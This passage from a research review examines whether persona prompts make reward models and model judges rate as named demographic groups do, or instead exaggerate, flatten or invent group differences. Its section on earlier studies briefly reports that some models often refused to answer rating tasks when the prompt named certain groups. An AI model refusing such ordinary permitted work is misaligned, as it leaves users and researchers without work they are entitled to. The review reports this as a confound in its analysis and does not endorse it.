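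The strongest evidence that language models overstate group differences comes from American politics. In one study, models placed the two parties further apart than the parties' supporters placed themselves, and further apart than human guessers did. In a separate survey, models' answers made political views appear to determine attitudes toward banks and gender roles. The two studies have different weaknesses, so those weaknesses are unlikely to explain both results. There is also strong evidence from Europe that models exaggerate the influence of personal values, but it comes from a single study of two models.

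It is much less certain that language models exaggerate differences between countries. Chen and colleagues' international sample was too small to measure these differences, and Suchecki and Florès found that country accounted for a smaller share of the predictable variation in the models' answers than in people's. Country labels can still be informative. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of the same European survey in which adding the label raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero to 0.52.

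Language models can produce differences between groups of employees that are about the right size. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and then changed one detail at a time. The models answered questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06.

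These comparisons are approximate. Real managers differ from other employees in more than their role, whereas the researchers changed only the role. The human sample had just 263 people, 76% of them women, so it could not measure small gender differences precisely. Still, the results count against the idea that models exaggerate every trait named in a prompt.

An average over many questions can also hide distortions in a few. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two small models on 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey. Adding a persona with up to eight traits did not clearly improve results overall. Results changed very little on most questions but a great deal on a few, and the errors fell disproportionately on groups with few respondents. A developer who wants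 to steer a preference model by age or gender therefore can't rely on results for political groups or on an average across topics. The developer needs to test the age or gender label on the kind of judgment the model will make.

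## What do persona prompts do to trained reward models?

In the main test so far, persona prompts had little consistent effect on reward models and usually made them match the named group slightly less well. Newer reward models do react to descriptions of people, but mostly in ways that don't change which response they score higher.

The main test comes from Elle, who used four datasets to study seven open reward models released in 2023. Two datasets, OpinionQA and PRISM, measure whose opinions a model matches. OpinionQA is built from the Pew polls, and PRISM is a collection of chatbot conversations in which people from many countries rated the responses. The other two, BBQ and StereoSet, measure stereotypes.

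### Whose opinions do reward models match without a persona?

Without a persona, the match score depended mainly on the model. It ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for Pythia 7B when compared with PRISM respondents as a whole. The choice of group mattered less, but the groups tended to rank in a similar order across models on OpinionQA. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but much lower for ethnic groups (0.30). Correlations on PRISM were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the trait. People from the American South and people with less formal education tended to match best, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views matched worst.

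Elle treats the shared order as a sign of bias, reasoning that models with independent preferences would give every group about the same average rank. But, as with the women's ratings of the Reddit comment, an evenly spread prediction scores well against any group whose answers are scattered. A reward model that gives all four answers to a question the same score has a match score of 0.83 against a group whose answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but only 0.59 against a group that splits 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%. Seven models like this would all have a higher match score for the first group. People with extreme political views probably agree with each other more than most groups do, which may partly explain their low rank.

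### Do the match scores depend on an arbitrary scale?

Softmax produces shares that depend on the scale of a model's scores. As *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) points out, that scale is arbitrary, so the gaps between scores are not comparable across models. The table shows how much this can matter, using four invented reward models and the group whose answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

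| Scores for the four answers | Order of answers | Shares after softmax | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | Correct | 29%, 26%, 24%, 21% | 0.87 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | Correct | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 0.84 |
| 30, 20, 10, 0 | Correct | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.67 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | Backwards | 21%, 24%, 26%, 29% | 0.79 |

A model that ranks the answers backwards can outscore one that ranks them correctly, just because its scores are close together. For PRISM, Elle used Jensen-Shannon distance, which makes the problem worse. The backwards model would get 0.75, and the correct model with the widest gaps between its scores would get 0.37. The range from 0.732 to 0.930 may therefore reflect the spread of the models' scores as much as their opinions.

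One way to avoid this problem is to look only at which of two responses a model scores higher. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, did this for nine newer reward models, without personas, and counted how often each model agreed with PRISM users about the better response. Across models, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion. Small groups probably inflate the religion figures, since one model's gap of 10.1 points was compatible with chance. Still, many of the differences were statistically significant, so softmax does not fully explain the unequal representation.

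Steering tests compare a model with itself, which avoids part of the problem. A persona prompt could still move the scores closer together or further apart, which would change the match score without changing the order of the answers.

### What happened when Elle added a persona?

Elle put a persona before each OpinionQA question, in all three prompt forms. The personas covered 12 traits and, by Elle's count, 180 groups, which probably means 60 groups in each form. Elle then compared how well the reward models matched the named group before and after steering.

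| Prompt form | Effect size | Split between rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.086 | 55% to 45% |
| Instruction to answer as a group member | 0.148 | 59% to 41% |
| Question with its answer | 0.064 | 54% to 46% |

The effect sizes come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in match score by size, then adds up the ranks of the rises and the falls separately. If steering had no consistent effect, each sum would be about half of the total. The last column, calculated from Elle's test statistics, shows that the actual splits were not far from even. It doesn't show whether the rises or the falls had the larger sum, but Elle also ranked the steered and unsteered versions, and most models matched the target groups better without steering.

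All three effects were highly significant, with $p < 0.001$. That is compatible with their being tiny, because the effect size is

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{z}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $z$ measures how far the split is from even, in units of the variation expected by chance. Elle's statistics fit an $N$ of 3,451, which is seven models times 493 questions. The square root of that is about 59, so even the effect of 0.064 gives a $z$ of 3.7, and anything above about 3.3 counts as $p < 0.001$. With so many comparisons, an effect of 0.06 is enough to pass, although researchers conventionally call 0.1 small. The evidence is also weaker than $z$ suggests, since the seven models answered the same questions and the comparisons are not independent.

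A small effect size here means that the match scores did not move consistently in one direction, though they may still have moved. Elle also measured how much each model's match score varied from one persona to another. It varied little for Beaver, DeBERTa and Pythia 7B, and more for some of the others. The persona seems to have had little effect on some models, while others changed without reliably matching the group better. The $N$ of 3,451 also suggests that Elle averaged over the groups before running the test, in which case a label that raised the match score could have canceled out one that lowered it.

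### Does a persona make a reward model favor stereotypes?

BBQ consists of short stories with a question about who did something. In one, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. Some versions don't give enough information, so the right answer is "unknown", while others add a sentence that gives the answer. StereoSet gives a sentence about a person with three possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is nonsense.

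Without personas, the seven models had little in common on these tests. On BBQ, Beaver and DeBERTa leaned toward the stereotyped answer, while the two Pythia models leaned toward "unknown". Ultra, one of the most accurate models on BBQ, preferred the stereotyped continuation on StereoSet, as did LLMBlender. Beaver, DeBERTa and Pythia 1B chose each of the three continuations, including the nonsensical one, about equally often.

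Some of these results look more like comprehension errors than bias. When the BBQ story contained the answer and Elle removed "unknown" from the options, Beaver picked the stereotyped answer 50% of the time when that answer was correct and 60% of the time when it was incorrect. A model that can't use a fact in the story is unlikely to use a persona well.

Elle repeated StereoSet with personas on five of the models, leaving out Starling and Ultra for lack of computing power. The table shows how many statistical tests were significant in each direction.

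| Reward model | Toward stereotyped text | Toward anti-stereotyped text |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBlender | 92% | 0% |
| Beaver | 73% | 0% |
| Pythia 7B | 22% | 8% |
| Pythia 1B | 2% | 38% |
| DeBERTa | 0% | 72% |

Elle concludes that steering made LLMBlender and Beaver more likely to reward stereotyped text and DeBERTa less likely, with only marginal changes in the Pythia models, though 38% is not marginal. The paper describes the test in one place as comparing steered results with unsteered ones, and in another as comparing stereotyped with anti-stereotyped choices. If the second description is right, LLMBlender's 92% may mostly reflect the preference it had before steering.

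The persona's content may not have mattered much either. The labels covered income, ethnicity, religion and gender, and real members of such different groups are unlikely to all differ from the average in the same direction. Yet Beaver's significant results all went toward stereotyped text, and DeBERTa's all went toward anti-stereotyped text. That looks more like a reaction to having extra text in the prompt than to its content. With the self-description, DeBERTa also chose nonsense more often for all five ethnic labels, so its apparent improvement could partly be a weaker preference for coherent text. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found a similar pattern without personas. Among the high-ranked reward models it tested, the three with the strongest preference for anti-stereotyped text were the only ones that did not prefer a coherent sentence to an irrelevant one.

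StereoSet measures stereotypes about the people in its sentences, so even a clear shift toward stereotyped text would not show that the model caricatures the group in the persona. If the persona is a woman over 65 and the sentence is about a plumber, the result reflects what the model associates with plumbers. To find a caricature of older women, a researcher would need to know which continuations older women choose and whether the persona makes the model exaggerate those choices. Elle's OpinionQA test includes the groups' real answers, but Elle reports only match scores, not the gaps between steered groups, so readers cannot tell whether the models exaggerated.

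### What if the response states an identity?

Reward models' scores change much more when the identity is in the response. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Reddit answers, treating upvotes as preferences, then put short sentences such as "I am a woman." in front of the answers. When two answers differed only by that sentence, a model based on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum scored the one with the sentence higher 98.8% of the time.

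That number makes the effect look larger than it is, because even a slight consistent preference will decide nearly every comparison between otherwise identical answers. The effect on accuracy is more informative. The model normally agreed with the Reddit users about which answer was better 79% of the time. When the worse answer began with "I am a woman." and the better one had no such sentence, agreement fell to 61%. In a model trained on a forum about workplace problems, adding a "man" sentence to the better answer and a "woman" sentence to the worse one lowered agreement to 47%, slightly below chance.

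The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on the Reddit forums favored women over men, and usually Black over Hispanic over White, with having no identity sentence ranked last. Models trained on Anthropic's collection of machine-written responses favored having no identity sentence, and favored "white" over "black". The underlying language models had different preferences before this training, but their preferences converged after it, so Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the preference data. They also greatly reduced its effect on accuracy by adding random identity sentences to both answers during training.

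The sentence described whoever wrote the answer rather than the person judging it, so this was not persona steering. But it shows that reward models can be very sensitive to a few words about identity. Insensitivity to such words therefore can't explain why Elle's personas had so little effect.

### Which part of a score can a persona change?

The difference makes more sense if the reward is split into three parts:

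$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

Here $a$ depends only on the prompt, $b$ depends only on the response, and $c$ depends on how well the response fits the prompt. When a reward model compares two responses to the same prompt, $a$ is the same for both and cancels out. A persona prompt doesn't change the responses, so it can't affect $b$ and can steer the model only through $c$. Kumar and colleagues' sentences were in the responses, so they could act through $b$ and affect every comparison.

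To learn the right $c$ for a group, a reward model would need examples in which people from different groups judged the same responses and the prompt identified each person's group. Ordinary training data doesn't include this information. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about individual users. They tested newer reward models on pairs of good responses, only one of which met a particular user's needs. Adding a selection of the user's past questions to the prompt made the models less accurate, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the mismatch with the models' training. But Ghate and colleagues found that stating a user's values or preferred style improved accuracy, so reward models can use some kinds of information in a prompt.

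### How do newer reward models react to labels?

Two studies from 2026 kept the response fixed and changed the person in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the more useful one for steering. It tested a recent Skywork reward model on requests for which race and gender should make no difference, such as asking for cooking instructions. Each request came in two versions that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a White person, or a woman or a man. The same response scored about 0.24 points higher on average when the request mentioned a White person rather than a Black person, and about 0.24 points higher when it mentioned a man rather than a woman.

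Most of this is $a$, which has no effect on the choice between responses to one prompt. Demir and colleagues note that training doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. But $c$ also had a smaller effect. Switching from the Black to the White version added 0.33 points to responses that a language model had written for the White version, but only 0.15 to those it had written for the Black version. If a response of each kind were tied under the Black version, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the one written for the White version a 54% chance of winning under the White version. For gender, the figure is 57%.

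Effects of this size can still matter once a chatbot trains on the scores. After Demir and colleagues trained one for 1,000 steps, model judges rated its responses worse than before on all four measures of equal treatment. The problems included stereotypes, changes in the advice itself and unsolicited comments about race or gender.

This study comes closest to finding caricature in a reward model, because the label made the reward model favor text that a language model had tailored to the group. But nobody asked members of the groups which responses they liked. The label was also a description of a person in the request, not an instruction for the reward model to judge as that person.

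*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) used psychological profiles instead of demographic labels. Three reward models scored the same answer to each of 127 questions with and without a description of the user. The table shows the change in score, in standard deviations, for two of the six profiles.

| Reward model | Distressed and vulnerable | Driven and assertive |
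|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 |

The evidence doesn't support Harry and colleagues' interpretation of this result, which is that the models disagree about what distressed people want, with one predicting that they will like the answer and another that they will dislike it. With only one answer per question, the experiment can't separate $a$ from $c$, and lowering the scores of all possible answers by the same amount would leave a model's preferences unchanged. DeBERTa and Skywork also lowered their scores by nearly the same amount for two very different people, so they seem to have reacted mainly to the presence of a profile.

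### Two ways to miss a group

A reward model can fail to represent a group by not changing its preferences when it should, or by changing them toward a stereotype. A match score can be the same for both failures. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer response A to response B. A reward model that ignores the group label predicts that 50% of each group prefer A, which erases the difference between the groups. One that exaggerates predicts 60% for the first group and 40% for the second, which doubles the difference. Both models are off by 5 points for each group, so both have a match score of 0.95.

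The remedies differ too, since a prompt that makes the model respond more strongly to the label might help in the first case but would worsen the exaggeration in the second. Elle's results point mostly to the first failure in some models and to inconsistent movement in others. Whether newer reward models exaggerate is still an open question, because none of these studies compares the gap between two steered groups with the gap between the real groups.

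## Do persona prompts make model judges rate as the named group does?

Persona prompts don't reliably make model judges rate texts as the named group does. In the most detailed test so far, they moved base models slightly closer to the groups, but on average brought instruction-tuned models, which developers normally use as judges, no closer. The test also measured whether each label shifted the ratings by as much as the group really differs, which the studies of reward models did not. On offensive comments, the label "Black" made tuned judges exaggerate a real difference, and the label "woman" made them show a difference that doesn't exist.

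### How the test worked

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. These were the base and instruction-tuned versions of 11 models, plus one model that came only in a tuned version. The models rated, on a five-point scale, how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. The human data consisted of 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people who had given their gender, age, race and education.

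The effect of a profile naming a group is again the resulting change in the judge's match score with that group. On a five-point scale, moving 4% of the judge's probability one rating closer to the group's answers raises the score by 0.01.

### Whom do judges match without a persona?

Without a profile, the judges matched White raters better than Black raters, by 0.089 on average for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. They also matched college-educated raters better than raters with either less or more education. They matched men and women about equally.

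Much of the gap between groups in base models comes from the number of raters. Groups with more raters per text give more scattered answers, which better match a base model's spread-out predictions. Occhipinti and colleagues checked this by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The gaps in base models shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The gaps in tuned models also shrank, but every tuned model still matched White raters best.

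The lean toward college-educated raters depends on the task. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 tuned models were closest to people with a high school education or less. The lean toward White raters may also depend on the task. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested one open model on irony, sarcasm and hate speech, and found no reliable difference between groups in how often the model disagreed with their labels.

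### What does adding a profile change?

Profiles improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. The model's top answer also agreed with the group's most common answer 3.2 percentage points more often, so the gain seems real.

Among the 12 tuned models, profiles helped five, made no difference to two and hurt the other five. Tuned models were still the better judges. Without any profile, they scored 0.077 higher than base models, which is more than five times what base models gained from profiles.

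Larger models were better judges but no easier to steer. Size correlated at 0.85 with the match score among tuned models, but at only 0.016 with the effect of a profile across all 23 models. A judge can get better at recognizing offensive comments without learning anything about how groups differ.

The tuned models' average is about zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. The losses were largest on offensiveness, where the profile lowered the match by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.035 for both Asian raters and women. The largest loss was for Black women, at 0.087, which is equivalent to moving about a third of the judge's probability one rating further from the group's answers.

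### Did the judges move by the right amount?

Occhipinti and colleagues also compared average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table's second column shows how far each group's real ratings were from the average of all raters. The other columns show how far the group's profile moved the judges' ratings.

| Task and group | Real difference from average | Shift in base judges | Shift in tuned judges |
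|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness: Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness: Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| Offensiveness: men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |
| Offensiveness: women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Politeness: White | −0.001 | +0.054 | +0.051 |
| Politeness: Black | +0.028 | +0.022 | +0.003 |
| Politeness: Asian | −0.027 | +0.047 | +0.029 |

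Black raters found the comments somewhat more offensive than the average rater did, and the matching profile moved tuned judges in the same direction, but about 50% too far. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet their profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails less polite than the average rater did, but their profile made the judges rate the emails as more polite.

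Other analyses of the same collection of comments support the result for women, and none gives a judge reason to raise its ratings when prompted to rate as a woman. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, note that the people who collected the ratings found no significant gender difference in offensiveness. In the sample of 1,000 ratings that Mehrotra and colleagues used, men gave slightly higher ratings than women, 1.77 compared with 1.58 on the five-point scale.

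The result for Asian raters is weaker than it looks, because a judge's shift should equal the group's difference from the human average only if the judge starts at that average. On politeness, the judges started far below it, and almost every profile raised their ratings. Subtracting one group's shift from another's removes the part they share and leaves the difference that the labels produced. This is only approximate because the groups did not rate exactly the same texts.

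| Difference between groups | Real raters | Base judges | Tuned judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness: women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness: Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Politeness: Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Intimacy: women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |
| Intimacy: Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |

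On this measure, tuned judges came close to the real difference between Asian and White raters on politeness. Their clearest error in direction was about Black raters, who found the emails more polite than White raters did, while the judges produced a larger difference the other way. Tuned judges still exaggerated the gap between Black and White raters on offensiveness, making it about one and a half times the real one ($g$ of about 0.26). The base models got that gap almost exactly right. Both kinds of judge understated the gap between women and men on intimacy. Judges therefore exaggerated, understated, reversed and invented differences, depending on the label and the task.

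How much a label should shift a judge's ratings also depends on the texts. In the ratings of offensive comments, Black women's average was 0.08 higher than White women's. But in *Social Bias Frames*, a collection of social media posts, Black and White women called almost exactly the same share of posts offensive, about 54%, according to figures in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026). The two groups may have rated different posts, so the comparison is rough, but a judge that always becomes harsher when given the label "Black" can't be right about both collections.

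### How can the same push help on one task and hurt on another?

Profiles seem to have shifted the judges' ratings in the same direction regardless of the group named. Such a shift can bring the ratings closer to one group's and move them further from another's, without reflecting any new information about either group.

Without a profile, the judges' politeness ratings averaged 0.38, while real raters averaged 0.58. Asian raters find emails less polite than other people do, so their average was about 0.55. If an Asian profile raises a judge's average by 0.029, to about 0.41, its error against Asian raters falls from 0.17 to 0.14, even though real Asian raters differ from others in the opposite direction. Any other prompt text that raised the ratings by the same amount would have reduced the error just as much.

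On offensiveness, the tuned judges had no such shortfall, so raising their ratings moved them further from the human ratings. The correlation between the rise in a judge's rating and the change in its match score was −0.93 on offensiveness and +0.75 on politeness. Among judges with the same profile, the correlation on offensiveness was −0.92. Only five of the 11 profiles moved the judges' politeness ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average.

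Occhipinti and colleagues say that tuned judges shift upward on offensiveness whatever the group, but their figures show slight downward shifts for the White and male profiles, so the label made some difference. Still, an improved match score is weak evidence that a judge has learned a group's view unless the researcher also checks whether another group's label would have improved the score as much.

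### Do majorities gain and minorities lose?

Occhipinti and colleagues summarize their results as gains for majority groups and losses for minority groups. They use "minority" to mean groups disadvantaged by known biases in language models. With tuned judges, the match improved for White raters, men, and people with a college degree or only a high school education, but got worse for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees.

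The results for race fit the summary, but those for education don't. People with graduate degrees aren't a disadvantaged group. Before the profile was added, the judges on average matched people with a high school education less well than college graduates, and they didn't favor men over women. The gain for college graduates also disappears when the researchers count only how often the judge's top answer agrees with the group's.

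Changing the wording removes the gains for tuned judges. In a second version of the test, the prompt imitated an interview in which the model had already described itself, for example with "I am White". Tuned judges then matched all 16 groups, including White raters and men, less well than they did without a profile. Base models still improved for all 16. Adding a profile therefore made tuned judges match Black raters less well with both wordings.

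The results are better described by whether a profile raised or lowered the ratings. On offensiveness, the three profiles that raised tuned judges' ratings (Black, woman and Asian) made them match the named group's ratings less closely. The White and male profiles lowered the ratings, and the match for these groups improved overall. The paper doesn't report how the education profiles shifted the ratings, so this pattern can't be checked for them. The base models rated comments as too offensive without a profile, and adding one mostly lowered their ratings and improved the match. Instruction tuning seems to play a part in the difference, possibly because it teaches models to be more cautious when a prompt mentions certain groups.

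### How much can six ratings per text show?

Each text had about six ratings on average, and dividing them by race often left only one Black or Asian rater. One rating can't show disagreement within a group, and comparing a judge with it can reward the judge for flattening the group's views. Suppose a quarter of a group would choose B, half would choose C and a quarter would choose D, but only one member has rated the text. A judge that reproduces those shares exactly scores 0.81 on average against that one rating, while a judge that assigns all probability to C scores 0.88.

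This could explain part of the tuned models' initial advantage, because those models concentrate their probability on one or two options. It is less likely to explain the effects of the profiles, which kept the same direction for 14 of the 16 groups when Occhipinti and colleagues counted only top answers.

They also resampled the raters and judges to see how much chance could affect the results. The loss for Black raters, averaged over the three tasks, was 0.033, with an interval from 0.020 to 0.048. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because resampling a group with only one rating returns the same rating every time, so the method leaves out the uncertainty where the data are thinnest.

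The average ratings are more trustworthy because they combine many texts. But only 251 people rated the offensive comments, about 50 each, so a few unusually strict raters could move a small group's average. The table of shifts also gives no margins of error for the real differences. The finding that judges overshoot for Black raters by half is therefore approximate. The finding that they invent a difference for women is better supported, because women do not rate higher in other analyses either.

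None of this shows whether a steered judge reproduces the disagreement within a group. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025), an older model, Llama 2 13B, labeled tweets about Brexit for hate speech as six different people. Agreement among the personas was between 0.58 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Among the six real raters, three Muslim immigrants and three people from a Western background, it was 0.35. Here the personas reduced differences instead of exaggerating them, and the persona of a Muslim migrant man best matched two raters from the Western group.

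### What had earlier studies found?

Results were already mixed in 2023. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) gave 17 models demographic profiles and had them label texts from seven datasets. The profiles changed more than 80% of a model's answers in the most extreme case, but raised accuracy by at most 8 percentage points. Five of the datasets had no information about their raters, so the researchers used profiles of people who had rated something else. Gains on those datasets can't come from representing the actual raters. On the two datasets that included the raters' own profiles, accuracy at predicting individual raters rose by only 1 to 4 points in the two models for which the paper makes this comparison.

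Sun and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4, on offensiveness and politeness. Their prompts asked the model to predict, for example, how offensive a White person would find a text, and did not tell it to play a role. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black raters would find a comment, but made no difference to GPT-4. It made both models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness ratings, where the newer tuned judges also got the direction wrong. Some models often refused to answer when the prompt named certain groups, which may have affected these results. Refusals are unlikely to explain the newer results, since every tuned model put at least 99.7% of its probability on the five answer letters.

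*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested GPT-4 on a task closer to that of a preference model. GPT-4 read a description of a real person and chose which of two answers that person had preferred. It was right 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On political survey questions it was right 63.5% of the time, and on a sample of 300 of these questions it did about as well as a majority vote of three people given the same description.

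GPT-4's stated confidence partly predicted its accuracy. When it rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100, its accuracy was 80% on the survey questions and 91% on PRISM's chatbot responses. But it was that confident in only 16% of the survey cases and 12% of the PRISM cases.

Another comparison by Dong and colleagues suggests that the persona contributed very little on PRISM. When they replaced the full description with only its least important trait, GPT-4's overall accuracy stayed at about 73%. GPT-4 probably succeeded mostly by recognizing which response people in general would prefer. On the survey questions, the same change lowered accuracy from about 63% to 59%, so the full description helped there.

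More detailed personas don't solve the problem. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available traits on five small open models. On politeness, four of the five did better with no traits than with any of the 31 combinations. On toxicity, four models did better with their best combination than with no traits, but the best of 255 combinations would probably beat that baseline somewhat by luck alone. Listing all eight traits was never the best choice.

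### Do newer and larger models do better?

Most of these tests used open or older models. Mehrotra and colleagues ran a similar test on leading commercial models from around the start of 2026, though companies have since released stronger ones. Their personas specified a gender, an age and a level of education. The table shows the average error in each model's estimates for the different groups, in percentage points.

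| Model | Offensiveness, no persona | Offensiveness, persona | Politeness, no persona | Politeness, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 12.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 14.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

Personas made almost no difference to how closely GPT-5.2 or Opus matched the named group's ratings. With only 1,000 human ratings per task, changes of a few tenths of a point are too small to be meaningful. On offensiveness, the persona made the other three models worse at matching the group, and Haiku much worse.

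Haiku's error is large enough to show its direction. The paper gives a base rate of 32% for offensiveness, which appears to be the share of ratings that counted as offensive. A model that underestimated this share could be wrong by at most about 32 points on average. Haiku was wrong by 48, so with a persona it must have called far too many comments offensive. Sonnet got worse on offensiveness and better on politeness, which is consistent with personas raising its ratings on both tasks, although the paper doesn't report the direction.

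The most favorable evidence comes from Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026). In *From Fallback to Frontline*, they instead asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. Their dataset was much denser, with about 54 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people rating each of 120 comments. For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single estimate from a person asked the same question. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

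A model can do well on this test by knowing how toxic people in general find a comment. To measure knowledge of how the groups differ, Amin and colleagues subtracted a model's estimate for one group from its estimate for another and compared the result with the real difference on each comment. For women and men, the best model, GPT-5.1, reached a correlation of 0.34, within the range of 0.27 to 0.35 that people reached on the same task. For men and non-binary people, people judging their own group reached 0.31, while several models were below 0.08. Even a perfect predictor would fall short of 1 because the real differences contain sampling error, especially with only 15 non-binary raters. Still, the models' accuracy about each group came mostly from what the groups have in common.

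Reasoning at length before answering sometimes made the estimates worse. Given a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that the insult was not aimed at non-binary people because they are not men, and estimated that 42% of them would find the comment toxic, when the real figure was 89%.

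## Why would a group label call up a stereotype?

A group label probably calls up a stereotype because much of the text a language model learned from describes groups from the outside or comes from their most vocal members. Later training on human preferences seems to cause a different problem called flattening, where the model loses answers that only a minority of the group would give. The evidence for both is indirect. Researchers can compare models' answers with people's, or compare models that were trained differently, but neither method traces a persona's answer back to the training text that produced it.

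### Text about a group and text by it

Most writing on the internet doesn't say what kind of person wrote it. A blind person who reviews a toaster has no reason to mention being blind, so a model that learns from the review can't connect it with blind people. The words "a blind person" are more likely to appear in writing about blind people, which is often written by sighted people. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that a model given a group label will therefore tend to answer as outsiders imagine the group would.

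To test this, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 people. For each of 16 identities, 100 members answered questions as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would. The identities covered race, gender, age, disability and four combinations of race and gender. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then gave 100 answers per question for each identity, after an instruction such as "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America." The researchers deleted phrases that named the identity and used six measures of wording, meaning and opinion to see whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

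The first question asked what it is like to have that identity in American society today. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each persona. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. The paper reports no such majority for the other 13 personas. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons for each persona. The models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

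Wang and colleagues suggest that the White persona came out worst on the first question because White Americans seldom mention their own race, so text containing the label mostly comes from other people. They also suggest that other people often discuss non-binary and blind people. They made this guess after seeing the results and did not check it against the training text.

The models might also resemble outsiders simply because both were producing an answer from a label, while the members were just answering a question. Anyone asked to speak as a blind person may feel obliged to mention blindness, whatever they have read. The differences may also be small, since the members' and outsiders' answers often did not differ significantly. A model can therefore be reliably closer to one set even when the two are very similar.

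Outsiders' writing also can't easily explain everything the models did. Wang and colleagues found that the models made identities more distinct from one another than the human imitators did. Some of this may come from flattening, because their test compares the distance between identities with the distance within them, and differences between groups are easier to detect when answers within each group barely vary.

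Names provide a more direct test, because online text often includes its author's name but rarely states the author's race. When the researchers replaced "a Black man" or "a Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre or Imani Pierre, the models' answers often moved closer to those of real Black men and women, as the explanation predicts, though not for Black men in Llama 2. But names helped less with White men and women. That fits the explanation less well, because it attributes the White persona's poor results to the same shortage of text labeled with the author's race. A name also suggests an age, a social class and perhaps a region, and any of these could have changed the answers.

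Members, outsiders and personas gave much the same answers, however, when they judged whether messages were toxic or rewrote complaints in a positive way. This is the most important finding for preference models, but it rests on only a few texts, and the larger tests found that labels did shift model judges' ratings of offensive comments. Still, outsiders' influence seems strongest when a model has to describe a group's life or politics, and weakest on the kind of judgment that preference models make.

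### Does predicting text erase minority answers?

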